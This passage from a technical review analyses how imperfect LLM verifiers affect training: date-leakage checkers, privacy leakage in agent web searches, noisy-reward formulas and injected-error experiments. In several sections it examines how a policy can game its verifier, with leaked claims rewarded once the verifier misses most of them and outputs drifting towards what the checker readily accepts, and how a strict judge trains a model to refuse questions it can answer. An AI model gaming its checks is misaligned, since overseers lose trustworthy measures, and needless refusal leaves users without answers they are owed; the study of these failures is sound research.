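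The TimeSPEC row indicates how consistent the checks are. TimeSPEC had already checked its claims, partly with web search, and removed those it judged to be leaks. The final evaluation used the same prompt for assigning dates, yet it still flagged claims that accounted for 2.7 to 4.2 per cent of the decision. Unless the model added new claims in its last step, which its instructions forbid, either the first check missed those leaks or the second raised false alarms.

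### What is known about missed leaks

A control set without retrieval contains almost no leaks, so a verifier that never flagged anything would score a perfect 0.0 per cent on it. To measure the miss rate, a developer needs outputs in which someone has independently identified the leaks, and must then count how many the verifier misses.

Zhang and colleagues defend the sensitivity of their measure differently, by comparing leakage on questions the model could have memorised with leakage on a control set. With a prompt alone, leakage for Qwen3.5 was 5.2 per cent on the first set and 0.6 per cent on the control set, a ratio of nearly nine. For the other two models the ratio was about five. This shows that the checker detects some real leaks, but not what proportion. A checker that found only one leak in five would also flag far more on the first set than on the control set, provided there was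 enough leakage to find.

The printed examples include at least one leak that TEMPO's verifier apparently missed. In *Luther v. Berryhill*, the forecast made with retrieval cited the Ninth Circuit's decision to reverse the denial of benefits, the outcome the model was supposed to predict. The verifier accepted a date of 1 April 2018 for the claim, two months before the cutoff, and the program counted it as clean. Zhang and Stadie say that each question's cutoff is the day its result became publicly determinable, so either the April date or the cutoff must be wrong. In both cases, the evidence contained the answer and the leakage count did not include it.

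The correct date might not have helped. When the cutoff is the day of the ruling, a correctly dated statement of the ruling passes because its date is not after the cutoff. The stock task avoids this problem because its cutoff is six months before the end of the period the model has to predict.

Such misses could help explain why retrieval scored highest on the legal task although the verifier flagged at most 4 per cent of its claims. Zhang and colleagues, using their own measure and a different set of court cases, found that 32.5 per cent of the decision rested on leaked claims when Qwen3.5 used retrieval. Part of this gap arises because their measure weights claims by influence. Another part may come from their rule of counting any claim that states the outcome as leaked, whatever its date, which would have caught the claim about the Ninth Circuit.

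Their checker first sorts claims into nine categories, only five of which require a date check. It automatically passes definitions and stable facts, and automatically fails outcomes and their consequences. Between 30 and 50 per cent of claims skip the date check this way, so a sorting mistake can decide the verdict.

Zhang and colleagues' example for explaining the system contains such a mistake. The question, which had a cutoff of 1 September, was whether regulators would penalise Elon Musk for his 2018 tweet about buying out Tesla. The model's claims included the tweet itself, the jump in Tesla's share price and the start of an investigation. All three were dated events, but the checker put them in the category for timeless definitions and passed them without a search. The verdicts were correct because the events happened before the cutoff, but the checker would also have passed a later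 event that it put in the same category.

The checker did catch the real leaks in that example. The model had given claims about Musk's settlement with the regulator a date of late August, and the date check changed it to 29 September. But the evaluation uses web search only when a date is missing or an LLM judges it implausible, so it doesn't search for claims with false dates that the LLM judges plausible.

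### How much leakage survives an LLM check

The closest thing to a measured miss rate comes from comparing forecasts before and after a check that follows the stages of TimeSPEC without web search. Zhang and colleagues measured the leakage with their full evaluation, which can use search. The last column below shows the percentage of the original leakage that remained, calculated from their results.

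| Test | Before the check | After the check | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks, Qwen3.5 | 26.0 | 10.3 | 40 |
| Salaries, Qwen3.5 | 58.5 | 11.3 | 19 |
| Legal, Qwen3.5 | 11.7 | 5.6 | 48 |
| Yes-or-no questions, Qwen3.5 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 31 |
| Yes-or-no questions, Kimi-K2.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 63 |
| Yes-or-no questions, Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 80 |

The share remaining is not a miss rate, because the forecaster can introduce new leaks when it rewrites, and removing some claims changes the influence of those that stay. The 80 per cent for Claude is particularly uncertain because it is a ratio of two very small numbers, both of which may include false alarms.

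The shares may also be too low, because the check and the evaluation use the same prompt to assign dates and so probably overlook some of the same leaks. A leak that both miss is counted in neither column, although it is present before and after. The first check missed the Durant claim, but the evaluation caught it because any claim that states the outcome fails automatically.

The checker in these results has a longer prompt and more categories than TEMPO's verifier, but both are limited by having to assign dates without searching. A miss rate of 50 per cent is therefore a reasonable assumption to test for TEMPO's verifier, though not an estimate of its actual rate. The salary result suggests that an LLM check can do much better when the leaks are explicit, as the terms of a signed contract usually are.

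### Judges that receive the missing facts

The difficulty is smaller when the judge does not have to rely on its own knowledge. Ding and colleagues describe Temporal Critique Fine-Tuning (TCFT), in which the judge receives the relevant date for one task but not for the other. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reads a question, a cutoff and a candidate answer, critiques the answer's use of information from after the cutoff, and ends with a verdict of right or wrong. The developer then trains a smaller model to reproduce these critiques. This involves no reward or reinforcement learning, but the smaller model still learns from GPT-5.4's judgement of leakage.

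In the first task, the model gives the date of an event that happened after the cutoff. GPT-5.4 receives the true date when it writes the critique, so it only has to compare two dates. In the second task, the model writes several factual claims about a topic in the style of Wikipedia. GPT-5.4 receives the topic, the cutoff and the answer, but has to supply the date for each claim from its own knowledge.

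| Task | Judge sees the true date | Leakage before and after, 7B model | Leakage before and after, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of an event | Yes | 76.75 → 0.75 | 69.80 → 5.80 |
| Wikipedia-style claims | No | 21.82 → 14.04 | 23.34 → 11.76 |

The two trained models are Qwen2.5 models with about 7 and 14 billion parameters. Leakage fell by 92 to 99 per cent where the judge had the date, and by 36 to 50 per cent where it did not. This gap would be expected if the judge's mistakes limited the training, but the tasks also differ in other ways. A model can avoid leakage entirely on the first task by answering that it does not know, while on the second it has to write several claims and keep them all within the cutoff.

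A further experiment shows that the critiques helped on the second task because they judged time. When Ding and colleagues replaced them with critiques that checked only whether the claims were true, the 7B model's leakage after training was 22.01 per cent, slightly higher than before training.

GPT-5.4 itself has trouble with cutoffs. When Ding and colleagues asked it to write the Wikipedia-style claims, 13.28 per cent of them leaked, a higher rate than the 14B model's after learning from GPT-5.4's critiques. Criticising an answer may be easier than writing one, so this figure is not the error rate of GPT-5.4's verdicts. But it shows that even a recent and capable model cannot be assumed to reliably separate facts from before and after a cutoff. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the critiques may vary with the judge, the style of critique and the evidence available.

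Using an exact date does not remove every source of error, because the first task counts a forecast as leaked if it gives the correct date, even by a lucky guess. GPT-5.4's leakage rate was 49.60 per cent when the cutoff was one day before the event and only 7.19 per cent when it was 30 days before. Ding and colleagues think that models struggle most with boundaries close to the event. Some answers may also have been false alarms, in which the model guessed that the event would happen immediately. Such guesses cannot fully explain every model's results, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked at similar rates for the two cutoffs, 44.00 and 40.52 per cent.

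### Private data in web searches

Leakage also occurs when information is secret for reasons other than its date. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studies research agents that combine a company's internal documents with web searches. An agent might learn from an internal document that traffic at the retailer Lee's Market grew by 15 per cent in 2020, then use that figure in a web search to answer the next question. Anyone who can see the searches may be able to reconstruct the secret, even if no single search reveals it.

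To detect leakage, Gurung and colleagues use one LLM as an adversary that sees only the web searches and tries to infer private facts. A judge then compares its guesses with a list of questions and answers drawn from the company's documents. The judge's task is comparatively simple because the list identifies the private facts, so the judge doesn't need to know anything else about the company.

The three measures of leakage are whether the adversary can infer what the agent was researching, whether it can answer specific questions about the private documents, and whether it can state private facts without being given the questions. The headline rate is the percentage of runs in which at least one answer or stated fact fully or partly matches the list.

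The judge will miss a leak if the secret is not on the list or if the adversary fails to infer something that a better-informed observer would notice. It can raise a false alarm when the adversary guesses correctly without help from the searches, or when a partial match reveals nothing important. Gurung and colleagues say that the second measure slightly overestimates leakage, because the questions point the adversary towards connections it might not have found alone.

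StepFun-3.5-Flash wrote the list of secrets and acted as both adversary and judge. Gurung and colleagues found similar trends when they repeated the evaluation with Anthropic's Opus 4.7. This makes it less likely that the results depend on one model's peculiarities, but both models could still miss the same leaks. People inspected all 1,001 tasks in the final benchmark for question quality, but that review did not cover the verdicts on leakage.

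Running the full evaluation after every training step would take a lot of compute, so Gurung and colleagues train the agent against a learned privacy classifier instead of the verifier. The classifier penalises both individual searches and what the searches reveal in combination, and the agent also receives rewards for completing the task. Penalties on individual searches give the agent more information than a single score for the whole run, because it can learn which search caused the problem.

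With this method, a small Qwen3 model's leakage rate fell from 34.0 to 6.5 per cent of runs, and its accuracy rose from 48.7 to 58.1 per cent. Training for accuracy alone had increased leakage. The classifier's mistakes affect what the agent learns, but the reported 6.5 per cent is affected by the adversary's and the judge's mistakes instead. The result is therefore stronger than the classifier's own score would be, though a more capable adversary might succeed in more than 6.5 per cent of runs.

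### Correcting a measured leakage rate

If both error rates are known, a developer can work back from the measured leakage rate to the true one. Let *p* be the true share of claims that leak, *m* the share of leaks that the verifier misses, and *f* the share of clean claims that it wrongly flags. The verifier flags the leaks it does not miss, plus some clean claims:

measured rate = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p)

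Solving for the true rate gives

p = (measured rate − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

After TEMPO training, the verifier flagged 2.5 per cent of Qwen3's claims on the stock test. The false-alarm rate, *f*, estimated from the control set is 0.7 per cent. If the verifier misses no leaks, the true leakage rate is 1.8 ÷ 99.3, or about 1.8 per cent. If it misses half of them, the true rate is 1.8 ÷ 49.3, or about 3.7 per cent. The next table applies the same calculation to all six of TEMPO's results, using the false-alarm rate from the matching control set. All figures are percentages.

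| Task and model | Measured rate | False-alarm rate | True rate if none missed | True rate if 50% missed | True rate if 80% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks, Qwen3 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 9.3 |
| Stocks, Qwen3.5 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 11.1 |
| Salaries, Qwen3 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 16.0 |
| Salaries, Qwen3.5 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| Legal, Qwen3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
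| Legal, Qwen3.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The judge's miss rate affects most of these results more than its false alarm rate does. The measured leakage rates are already low, so false alarms can inflate them only slightly, but missed leaks could put the true rates far above them.

False alarms matter more for the legal task, where the measured leakage rates are close to zero. The control set produced no flags, but this does not prove that *f* is zero. A verifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent would still have a one-in-five chance of flagging nothing in 90 forecasts of about six claims each, if its errors were independent. That rate would account for half of Qwen3.5's measured leakage.

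The calculation also assumes that the control set gives the right *f* for the trained model, and TEMPO's training record casts doubt on this. Suppose a policy never leaked and each output contained ten claims. If errors were independent and *f* were 0.7 per cent, the verifier would wrongly flag at least one claim in 57 per cent of groups of 12 outputs, so fewer than half of the groups would reach performance mode, the stage that rewards accuracy. But Qwen3 finished its stock training with all of its groups in that mode.

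The final percentages for the four stock and salary runs are 100, 98.8, 96.2 and 81.2, which are consistent with counts out of 80 groups. If that is how Zhang and Stadie calculated them, the verifier examined 960 of Qwen3's outputs at the end of stock training and flagged no claims. At eight claims per output, a false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent should have produced more than 50 flags.

The trained policy may have learned to make the kinds of claims that the verifier readily accepts. The verifier may also have had more trouble dating the control questions, which concern 2026, than the training questions, which concern 2020 to 2024. In either case, the false-alarm rate depends on the text as well as the verifier. If that rate was also close to zero on the stock test, Qwen3's true leakage rate would be 2.5 per cent if the verifier missed no leaks and 5.0 per cent if it missed half of them.

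The miss rate can change in the same way, which affects how much of the improvement is real. Before training, the verifier flagged 5.4 per cent of Qwen3's claims on the stock test. If *m* and *f* stayed the same throughout training, true leakage fell by 62 per cent whatever the value of *m*, which cancels when the rates before and after are compared. But if *m* rose from 20 to 70 per cent, true leakage would have gone from 5.9 to 6.1 per cent while the measured rate fell by more than half. Training could raise *m* because an output earns the same leakage reward whether it has no leaks or the verifier misses them all.

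## When does training survive a verifier that makes random mistakes?

A policy can still learn from a verifier that makes random mistakes, as long as the verifier accepts good outputs more often than bad ones. The mistakes weaken the training signal, and they do most harm when good outputs are rare or when a lot depends on a single verdict. TEMPO has the second problem because one flagged claim changes the rewards of all 12 outputs in a group.

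Verifier mistakes are random, as the term is used here, if all good outputs are equally likely to be falsely rejected and all bad outputs are equally likely to be falsely accepted. Mistakes are not random if they are tied to particular kinds of question or if the policy has learned to trigger them.

### Why the order of rewards survives

Let *a* be the probability that the verifier accepts a bad output, and *b* the probability that it rejects a good one. The true reward is 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one. A good output then earns 1 − *b* on average, and a bad output earns *a*. One formula covers both cases:

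expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

If the verifier accepts bad outputs with probability *a* = 0.1 and rejects good ones with probability *b* = 0.2, good outputs receive an average reward of 0.8 and bad ones 0.1. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.7, but good outputs still receive more, as they do whenever *a* + *b* is below 1. If *a* were 0.6 and *b* 0.4, the verifier would accept 60 per cent of both good and bad outputs, so its verdicts would carry no information. If *a* + *b* were above 1, it would accept bad outputs more often than good ones, and training would make the policy worse.

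Training compares outputs with one another, and the constant *a* raises every expected reward equally, so it has no effect on the average update. The factor of 0.7 shrinks the average update without changing its direction. A developer could compensate by training for about 1.4 times as many steps, or somewhat more in practice because wrong verdicts also make individual updates more erratic.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula and uses it to correct for known error rates. The first correction replaces each verdict with (verdict − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a* − *b*). In the example, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail −0.14, so good outputs again average 1 and bad ones 0. The second correction needs only *b* and gives a pass a weight of *b* and a fail a weight of *b* − 1, which is the same as subtracting 1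 − *b* from every verdict.

Under Cai and colleagues' own assumptions, only the size of the uncorrected update is wrong, though they describe the update as biased. Both corrections still improved on uncorrected training in their mathematics experiments, probably because of parts of GRPO that the simple formula leaves out, such as the division by the group's standard deviation and the limit on the size of each update. They also point out that GRPO's normalisation would cancel either correction if it were made to the rewards beforehand, so they insert the corrected values after that step.

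The formula assumes that *a* and *b* are the same for all outputs. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real verifiers can break this assumption, for instance when certain phrases make a false accept more likely.

### What changes when good outputs are rare

Suppose 5 per cent of the policy's outputs are good, and the verifier misjudges 10 per cent of good outputs and 10 per cent of bad ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are good, and 45 of those pass. Of the 950 bad outputs, 95 pass. Only 45 of the 140 rewarded outputs, about a third, are good.

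The table below repeats the calculation for other success rates. The last column assumes large groups and shows the average difference in GRPO advantage between good and bad outputs, as a percentage of the difference with a perfect verifier.

| Good outputs (%) | Outputs that pass (%) | Good outputs among those that pass (%) | Training signal left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.0 | 90 | 80 |
| 20 | 26.0 | 69 | 73 |
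| 5 | 14.0 | 32 | 50 |
| 1 | 10.8 | 8 | 26 |

The same verifier therefore removes a fifth of the signal on an easy task and three quarters on a very hard one. The loss is larger on hard tasks because false accepts increase the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

Small groups add another problem, because a false accept may be the only output rewarded. With eight outputs per question and a success rate of 5 per cent, 66 per cent of groups contain no good output. A perfect verifier would fail all eight, so the group would contribute nothing to learning. With a false-accept rate of 10 per cent, the verifier accepts at least one bad output in 57 per cent of these groups, and the update makes the accepted outputs more probable. Training therefore rewards only bad outputs in 38 per cent of all groups. If the errors are truly random, these updates favour no particular kind of bad output and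 largely cancel over many groups, but they make training less stable.

With a leakage verifier, leaks are the rare event late in training. If 5 per cent of outputs leak and the error rates are again 10 per cent, only about a third of the flagged outputs contain a leak, so most of the penalties fall on clean outputs.

### Injected errors in a coding task

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, corrupted the results of a nearly perfect verifier to measure how much random error training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs for 374 problems. The reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. They then evaluated the model on 90 other problems with uncorrupted tests.

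In the main experiment, a corrupted group had every pass or fail result inverted for every output. The researchers chose the corrupted groups at random, with a new draw each time a problem came up. With no corruption, the trained model scored 89.0 out of 100. The score stayed within 1 point of that with up to 20 per cent of groups corrupted, then fell by 1.4 points at 25 per cent and 2.0 points at 30 per cent, relative to clean training. Performance dropped substantially at 40 per cent corruption and above. At 40 per cent, the model solved 75.6 per cent of problems on the first attempt, compared with 81.4 per cent after clean training.

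The confidence intervals are wider than these small losses. At 20 per cent corruption, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues therefore say their results do not establish a general tolerance threshold, which is more cautious than the paper's title.

Inverting the scores of a whole group is also a mild form of error. If four outputs should score 1, 1, 0 and 0, inversion gives them 0, 0, 1 and 1, so every advantage keeps its size but changes sign. With 20 per cent of groups inverted, 20 per cent of the updates point exactly the wrong way and cancel an equal number of correct ones, which leaves 60 per cent of the original signal on average. An LLM verifier that judges outputs one by one is more likely to get one of them wrong than to invert them all.

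Plesner and colleagues compared four patterns of error, each with a corruption rate of 10 per cent. These are the final scores out of 100, with GLM4 9B as a second policy:

| Errors during training | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| All results for a group inverted together | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test inverted for the whole group | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| All tests inverted for single outputs | 86.3 | 83.5 |
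| Single test results inverted | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Model before training | 48.7 | 60.9 |

Errors on single outputs or single results lowered performance by 2 to 5 points, while errors shared by the whole group lowered it by at most 1.5. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two training runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the same broad pattern appeared in both models.

One probable cause is that separate errors create score differences in groups where all the outputs should score the same, whereas inverting the whole group leaves the scores equal and every advantage at zero. If eight outputs are all correct and each has a 10 per cent chance of a false reject, 57 per cent of such groups will contain at least one false reject. A single falsely rejected output in a group of eight gets an advantage of about −2.5. Groups in which every output is correct become more common as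 the policy improves, so separate errors do more damage late in training.

Some of the improvement in these experiments did not depend on the accuracy of the tests. An output without a properly marked block of code scored −0.25, and the researchers never corrupted this penalty. The untrained model often ran out of space before finishing its answer, so it could gain points by learning to finish and format its programs. This makes training look more tolerant of errors than it would be if every part of the reward were noisy.

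A smaller test on graduate-level science questions gave similar results. Qwen3 8B scored 54.0 per cent before training, 60.0 after clean training and 60.3 after training with 30 per cent of groups inverted. Each setting had only one run, and the errors were again the mild kind that affects whole groups.

### Real LLM verifiers with different error rates

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with LLM verifiers, which read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the policy finished at 86.9, close to the 88.4 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, it peaked at 70.4 and fell to 65.2, although the scores the verifier gave it kept rising. Both verifiers recognised more than 90 per cent of the correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. Plesner and colleagues did only one run with each verifier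 and did not establish which errors caused the decline.

A larger comparison used tasks without unit tests. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to answer medical, legal and financial questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts the answer should mention. The verifier decided whether the answer met each criterion, and a program combined the verdicts into a reward.

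The researchers screened 52 candidate verifiers and selected 12 for training. They then scored the trained policies with three expensive reference judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5). Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open-weight model from Google, scored on average 1 point out of 100 below those from the best training verifier. Grading with Gemma cost an estimated 98.8 per cent less than grading with the reference judges. An even cheaper verifier cost 99.7 per cent less, and its policies came within 2.7 points of the best on average, but on one set of medical questions they fell 6.2 points short and achieved less than half of the available improvement.

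Agreement with the reference judges did not reliably predict which verifier would produce the best policy. Plesner and colleagues measured agreement by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a verifier accepts too much or rejects too much. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76. Training with Gemma produced one of the best policies, while the 8B policy that used Qwen3 8B as its own verifier ended up worse than before training. LFM2 24B had an F1 of 0.54, yet it still improved the 8B policy on the hard medical questions, though it left the 1.7B policy well below its starting score.

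If errors were random in the sense of the formula, two verifiers with the same values of *a* and *b* should train similar policies. Verifiers with the same F1 can differ in *a* and *b*, so the Qwen3 result does not by itself rule out random errors. But it shows that a developer cannot predict whether training will succeed from a single measure of a verifier's accuracy.

Rubrics also make training more tolerant of random errors. The medical questions had about 12 criteria each. If the criteria have equal weight and the errors are independent, averaging 12 verdicts reduces the random error in the reward by a factor of about 3.5 compared with a single verdict. A false accept on one criterion then changes the total only slightly, whereas TEMPO's gate does no such averaging.

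Plesner and colleagues also did not train a policy with any of the three reference judges, so the small gaps are relative to the best of the imperfect training verifiers, not to an accurate one. They chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing how well its policies scored, and they did not run controlled repeats to separate the verifier's effect from chance.

Plesner and colleagues add that the judges may share biases. If the training verifier and all three reference judges overrated the same kind of answer, a policy that learned to write such answers would score well without being better. Averaging over the three judges would not remove a bias they all shared. As a partial check, two human experts reviewed 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no errors, but 50 verdicts are too few to reveal an uncommon bias. The study is stronger evidence that a developer need not buy the most expensive verifier than that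 training tolerates a verifier's errors.

### Improvement with a reward that carries no information

A policy can sometimes improve even when *a* + *b* equals 1. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the open language model OLMo-2 on arithmetic problems and assigned rewards at random, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to earn one.

In one experiment, two versions of the model from different stages of its original training received the same stored answers and the same random rewards. The earlier version started at 2.5 per cent accuracy and gained 0.6 or 2.9 points on average, depending on which version had written the answers. The later version started at 13.5 per cent and gained 4.5 or 13.7 points on average, and its best run reached 80 per cent.

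Such gains are consistent with the formula, which describes the average information in the reward. A particular sequence of random updates can still push a model towards behaviour it already has but seldom uses, such as reasoning in steps. The instructions also mattered. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one version's score on real problems rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, its score never exceeded 23 per cent.

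A rising score is therefore weak evidence that the verifier was accurate. A better test is whether the policy does worse when the developer makes the verifier less accurate. Qwen3 8B did worse in the coding experiments once 40 per cent of groups were corrupted, which shows that the test results were contributing to training. For TEMPO, a developer could run a comparable test by training one policy with the usual verifier and another with randomly assigned flags, then using an independent measure of leakage to compare them.

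### Errors in a filter or a repair step

A verifier can also affect training by choosing the examples. In *Decouple to Forget*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) train a model to stop revealing particular sensitive facts while still answering the rest of the question. A verifier judges whether an answer discloses such a fact, and the developer uses it to find the smallest set of facts to remove and to filter newly written answers. The model then learns to prefer an answer that passed the filter over the original answer that leaked.

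Here a false reject loses a usable answer, which the developer can replace by generating another, but a false accept puts a leaking answer into the training data as an example to imitate. If half of the candidate answers leak and 10 per cent of verdicts are wrong at random, 10 per cent of the accepted answers will leak. That share rises to 20 per cent if 20 per cent of verdicts are wrong. If only a fifth of the candidates leak, the shares fall to about 3 and 6 per cent.

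If a filter of this kind runs once, before training, its mistakes stay in the data and the model sees the same ones on every pass. In the coding experiments, the errors changed at every encounter, so they could cancel out. The tolerance that Plesner and colleagues measured there may not carry over to a fixed set of wrong labels.

*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) injected errors into a verifier that looks for leakage. The task is to predict at admission whether a hospital patient will die. The data contain information recorded later, such as the length of the stay, which a valid prediction cannot use. A selection program picks the columns that most improve the prediction, and these reliably include all three that leak. The verifier traces where each column came from, and a repair program removes the columns it flags.

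The verifier made no mistakes on 90 labelled test cases, so the researchers deliberately corrupted its verdicts and repeated the repair on 10 versions of the task. They report a residual leakage "rate" of 0.6 when the verifier missed 20 per cent of leaks. This cannot sensibly be the share of leaking columns that survived, because the verifier still caught about 80 per cent of them.

Two other readings fit the design. The figure may be the average number of leaking columns left after the repair, since three columns, each with a 20 per cent chance of being missed, give exactly 0.6. Or it may mean that at least one leak survived in 6 of the 10 runs. That reading predicts a share of 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, and 6 out of 10 could easily occur by chance. The word "rate" favours the second reading, but the numbers are consistent with both.

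On either reading, a modest miss rate for each leak leaves at least one leak in a large share of submissions. Bao and colleagues conclude that the repair process passes on the verifier's errors without amplifying them. That is reasonable for a program that deletes columns, but no model learned from the corrupted verdicts, and training could amplify the errors.

### How false alarms affect TEMPO's gate

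TEMPO rewards accuracy only when none of the 12 outputs in a group contains a flagged claim. The calculations here of how random errors affect this gate are deduced from the design, and Zhang and Stadie do not report them.

Suppose all 12 outputs in a group are clean and the verifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean outputs. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 per cent. If the verifier wrongly flags 5 per cent, the chance is about 46 per cent, and nearly half of the groups that should train the policy to forecast better would train it only to avoid flags.

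Zhang and Stadie's estimated false-alarm rates of 0.0 to 0.7 per cent apply to single claims, so the rates for whole outputs are higher. With eight claims in each output and independent errors, the figures would be:

| Clean claims flagged (%) | Clean outputs flagged (%) | Clean groups in leakage mode (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 17.5 |
| 0.7 | 5.5 | 49.1 |

False alarms were evidently rare by the end of most training runs, but they could be more common earlier in training or on a task with more borderline dates.

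A false alarm wastes the group's information about accuracy and produces a misleading update. Training penalises the flagged output as heavily as a real leak, however good its forecast. If false alarms are random, the penalties fall on different outputs each time and partly cancel.

Random mistakes do not cancel completely, because a longer list of evidence gives the verifier more chances to make one. If it wrongly flags 0.7 per cent of claims, it would wrongly flag 5.5 per cent of outputs with eight claims but 10.6 per cent of those with 16. Errors that are random across claims therefore fall more often on outputs with longer lists, which gives the policy a reason to list less evidence. TEMPO's penalty for listing fewer than eight items limits how far the list can shrink.

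### How missed leaks affect TEMPO's gate

A missed leak has the opposite effect. If only one output in the group leaks and the verifier misses it, the group enters performance mode, which compares all 12 outputs on accuracy. If the leak improves the forecast, the leaking output then earns a higher reward than the clean ones.

Suppose that the 11 clean outputs are equally accurate and the leaking one is more accurate. If the verifier catches the leak, that output's advantage is −3.18. If it misses the leak, the advantage is +3.18, because GRPO gives a single unusual reward the same weight in either direction. With a miss rate of *m*, the average advantage of the leaking output is

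3.18 × (2m − 1)

The table compares this with a leak that does not change the forecast's accuracy, assuming no false alarms:

| Leaks missed (%) | Average advantage if the leak improves the forecast | Average advantage if it makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.18 | −3.18 |
| 20 | −1.91 | −2.54 |
| 50 | 0.00 | −1.59 |
| 80 | +1.91 | −0.64 |

With TEMPO's gate, training makes helpful leaks more probable on average once the verifier misses more than half of them. This limit is stricter than the basic formula's. A verifier that misses 60 per cent of leaks and raises no false alarms has *a* + *b* = 0.6, so a reward based only on its verdicts would still favour clean outputs. TEMPO's gate would favour the leak, because an output that passes the check is also rewarded for accuracy.

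The 50 per cent limit applies to an extreme case. If the clean forecasts differ in accuracy, a leaking one stands out less. With clean scores averaging 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15, a leak that produces a perfect forecast would have to go undetected about 58 per cent of the time before training favoured it. If two outputs in the group contain equally helpful leaks, the limit is about 65 per cent, because catching either one keeps the group in leakage mode. The protection is therefore weakest when leaks are rare, which is the state training is meant to reach.

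An output with several leaked claims is easier to catch than an output with one. If the verifier has an independent 50% chance of missing each leaked claim, it will miss both claims in an output with two a quarter of the time. The verifier is most likely to miss leaks that put one useful fact into one claim, like the terms of Kevin Durant's contract in the earlier example.

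## What does a model learn from mistakes that follow a pattern?

When a verifier's mistakes fall mostly on one kind of question, the model trained on its judgements can learn to refuse all questions of that kind, including ones it never saw in training. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) report 814 training runs on two language models. In the most striking case, a judge rejected eleven correct answers about the capitals of former states, and the model then refused to name 98 per cent of the former states' capitals it had known.

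Random mistakes partly cancel out because they are independent of what the policy writes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a mistake systematic when a feature of the response, such as a particular word or layout, causes it, and notes that a policy can learn to provoke or avoid such mistakes. In Yue and Vance's experiments, the pattern in the mistakes depended mainly on the questions.

### Training a model to answer or abstain

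Yue and Vance trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the verifier accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only if the verifier was more likely than not to accept the answer. In each run, they trained the model with GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions, with eight outputs per question, then tested it on about 750 others.

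In some runs, the verifier was an answer key, which compared the answer with reference strings. In others, it was one of five open-weight judges of about the policy's size, which was given only the question and the answer. The judge returned a probability that the answer was correct, and accepted the answer if that probability was above a threshold. Yue and Vance also tried two better-informed verifiers, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a small judge that was given the reference answer.

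At a threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 70 to 80 per cent of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies trained with it learned to answer almost everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the thresholds. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only about 35 per cent of the untrained model's answers. At a milder setting, which they call key-matched, it accepted as many answers as were correct according to the answer key.

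A judge this strict has to reject correct answers, whatever it knows. If a share *ρ* of the answers is correct and the judge accepts a smaller share *A*, then

share of correct answers rejected ≥ 1 − A/ρ

Yue and Vance used the questions about the best-known subjects in PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and works. Before training, 83 per cent of Llama's answers were correct. A judge that accepts 35 per cent of the answers must therefore reject at least 58 per cent of the correct ones (1 − 0.35/0.83). What the model learns depends on whether those rejections are spread evenly or concentrated on certain kinds of question.

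### Eleven rejected answers and a lost category

Of the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training, and the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers at the strictest setting. The judge had learned the facts, but its probability for a correct answer could still fall below the threshold of 0.98. For example, it gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic.

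After such a rejection, GRPO trains the model to abstain. Suppose six of the eight outputs name the right capital and two say "I don't know". If the judge accepts the capital, each of the six answers gets an advantage of +0.58 and each abstention gets −1.73. If the judge rejects it, the signs reverse, so each answer gets −0.58 and each abstention gets +1.73.

To test how widely Llama applied what it had learned, Yue and Vance wrote new questions about the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama correctly named 187 of the former capitals and all 65 of the present-day ones. After training with the Qwen judge, it refused to answer for 98 per cent of the former capitals it had named correctly, but only 1 per cent of the present-day ones. It said "I don't know" about Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, but still answered for Kazakhstan. For former capitals,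 training with three other judges at the same strictness produced refusal rates of 89 to 94 per cent, while training with the answer key produced a rate of 2 per cent.

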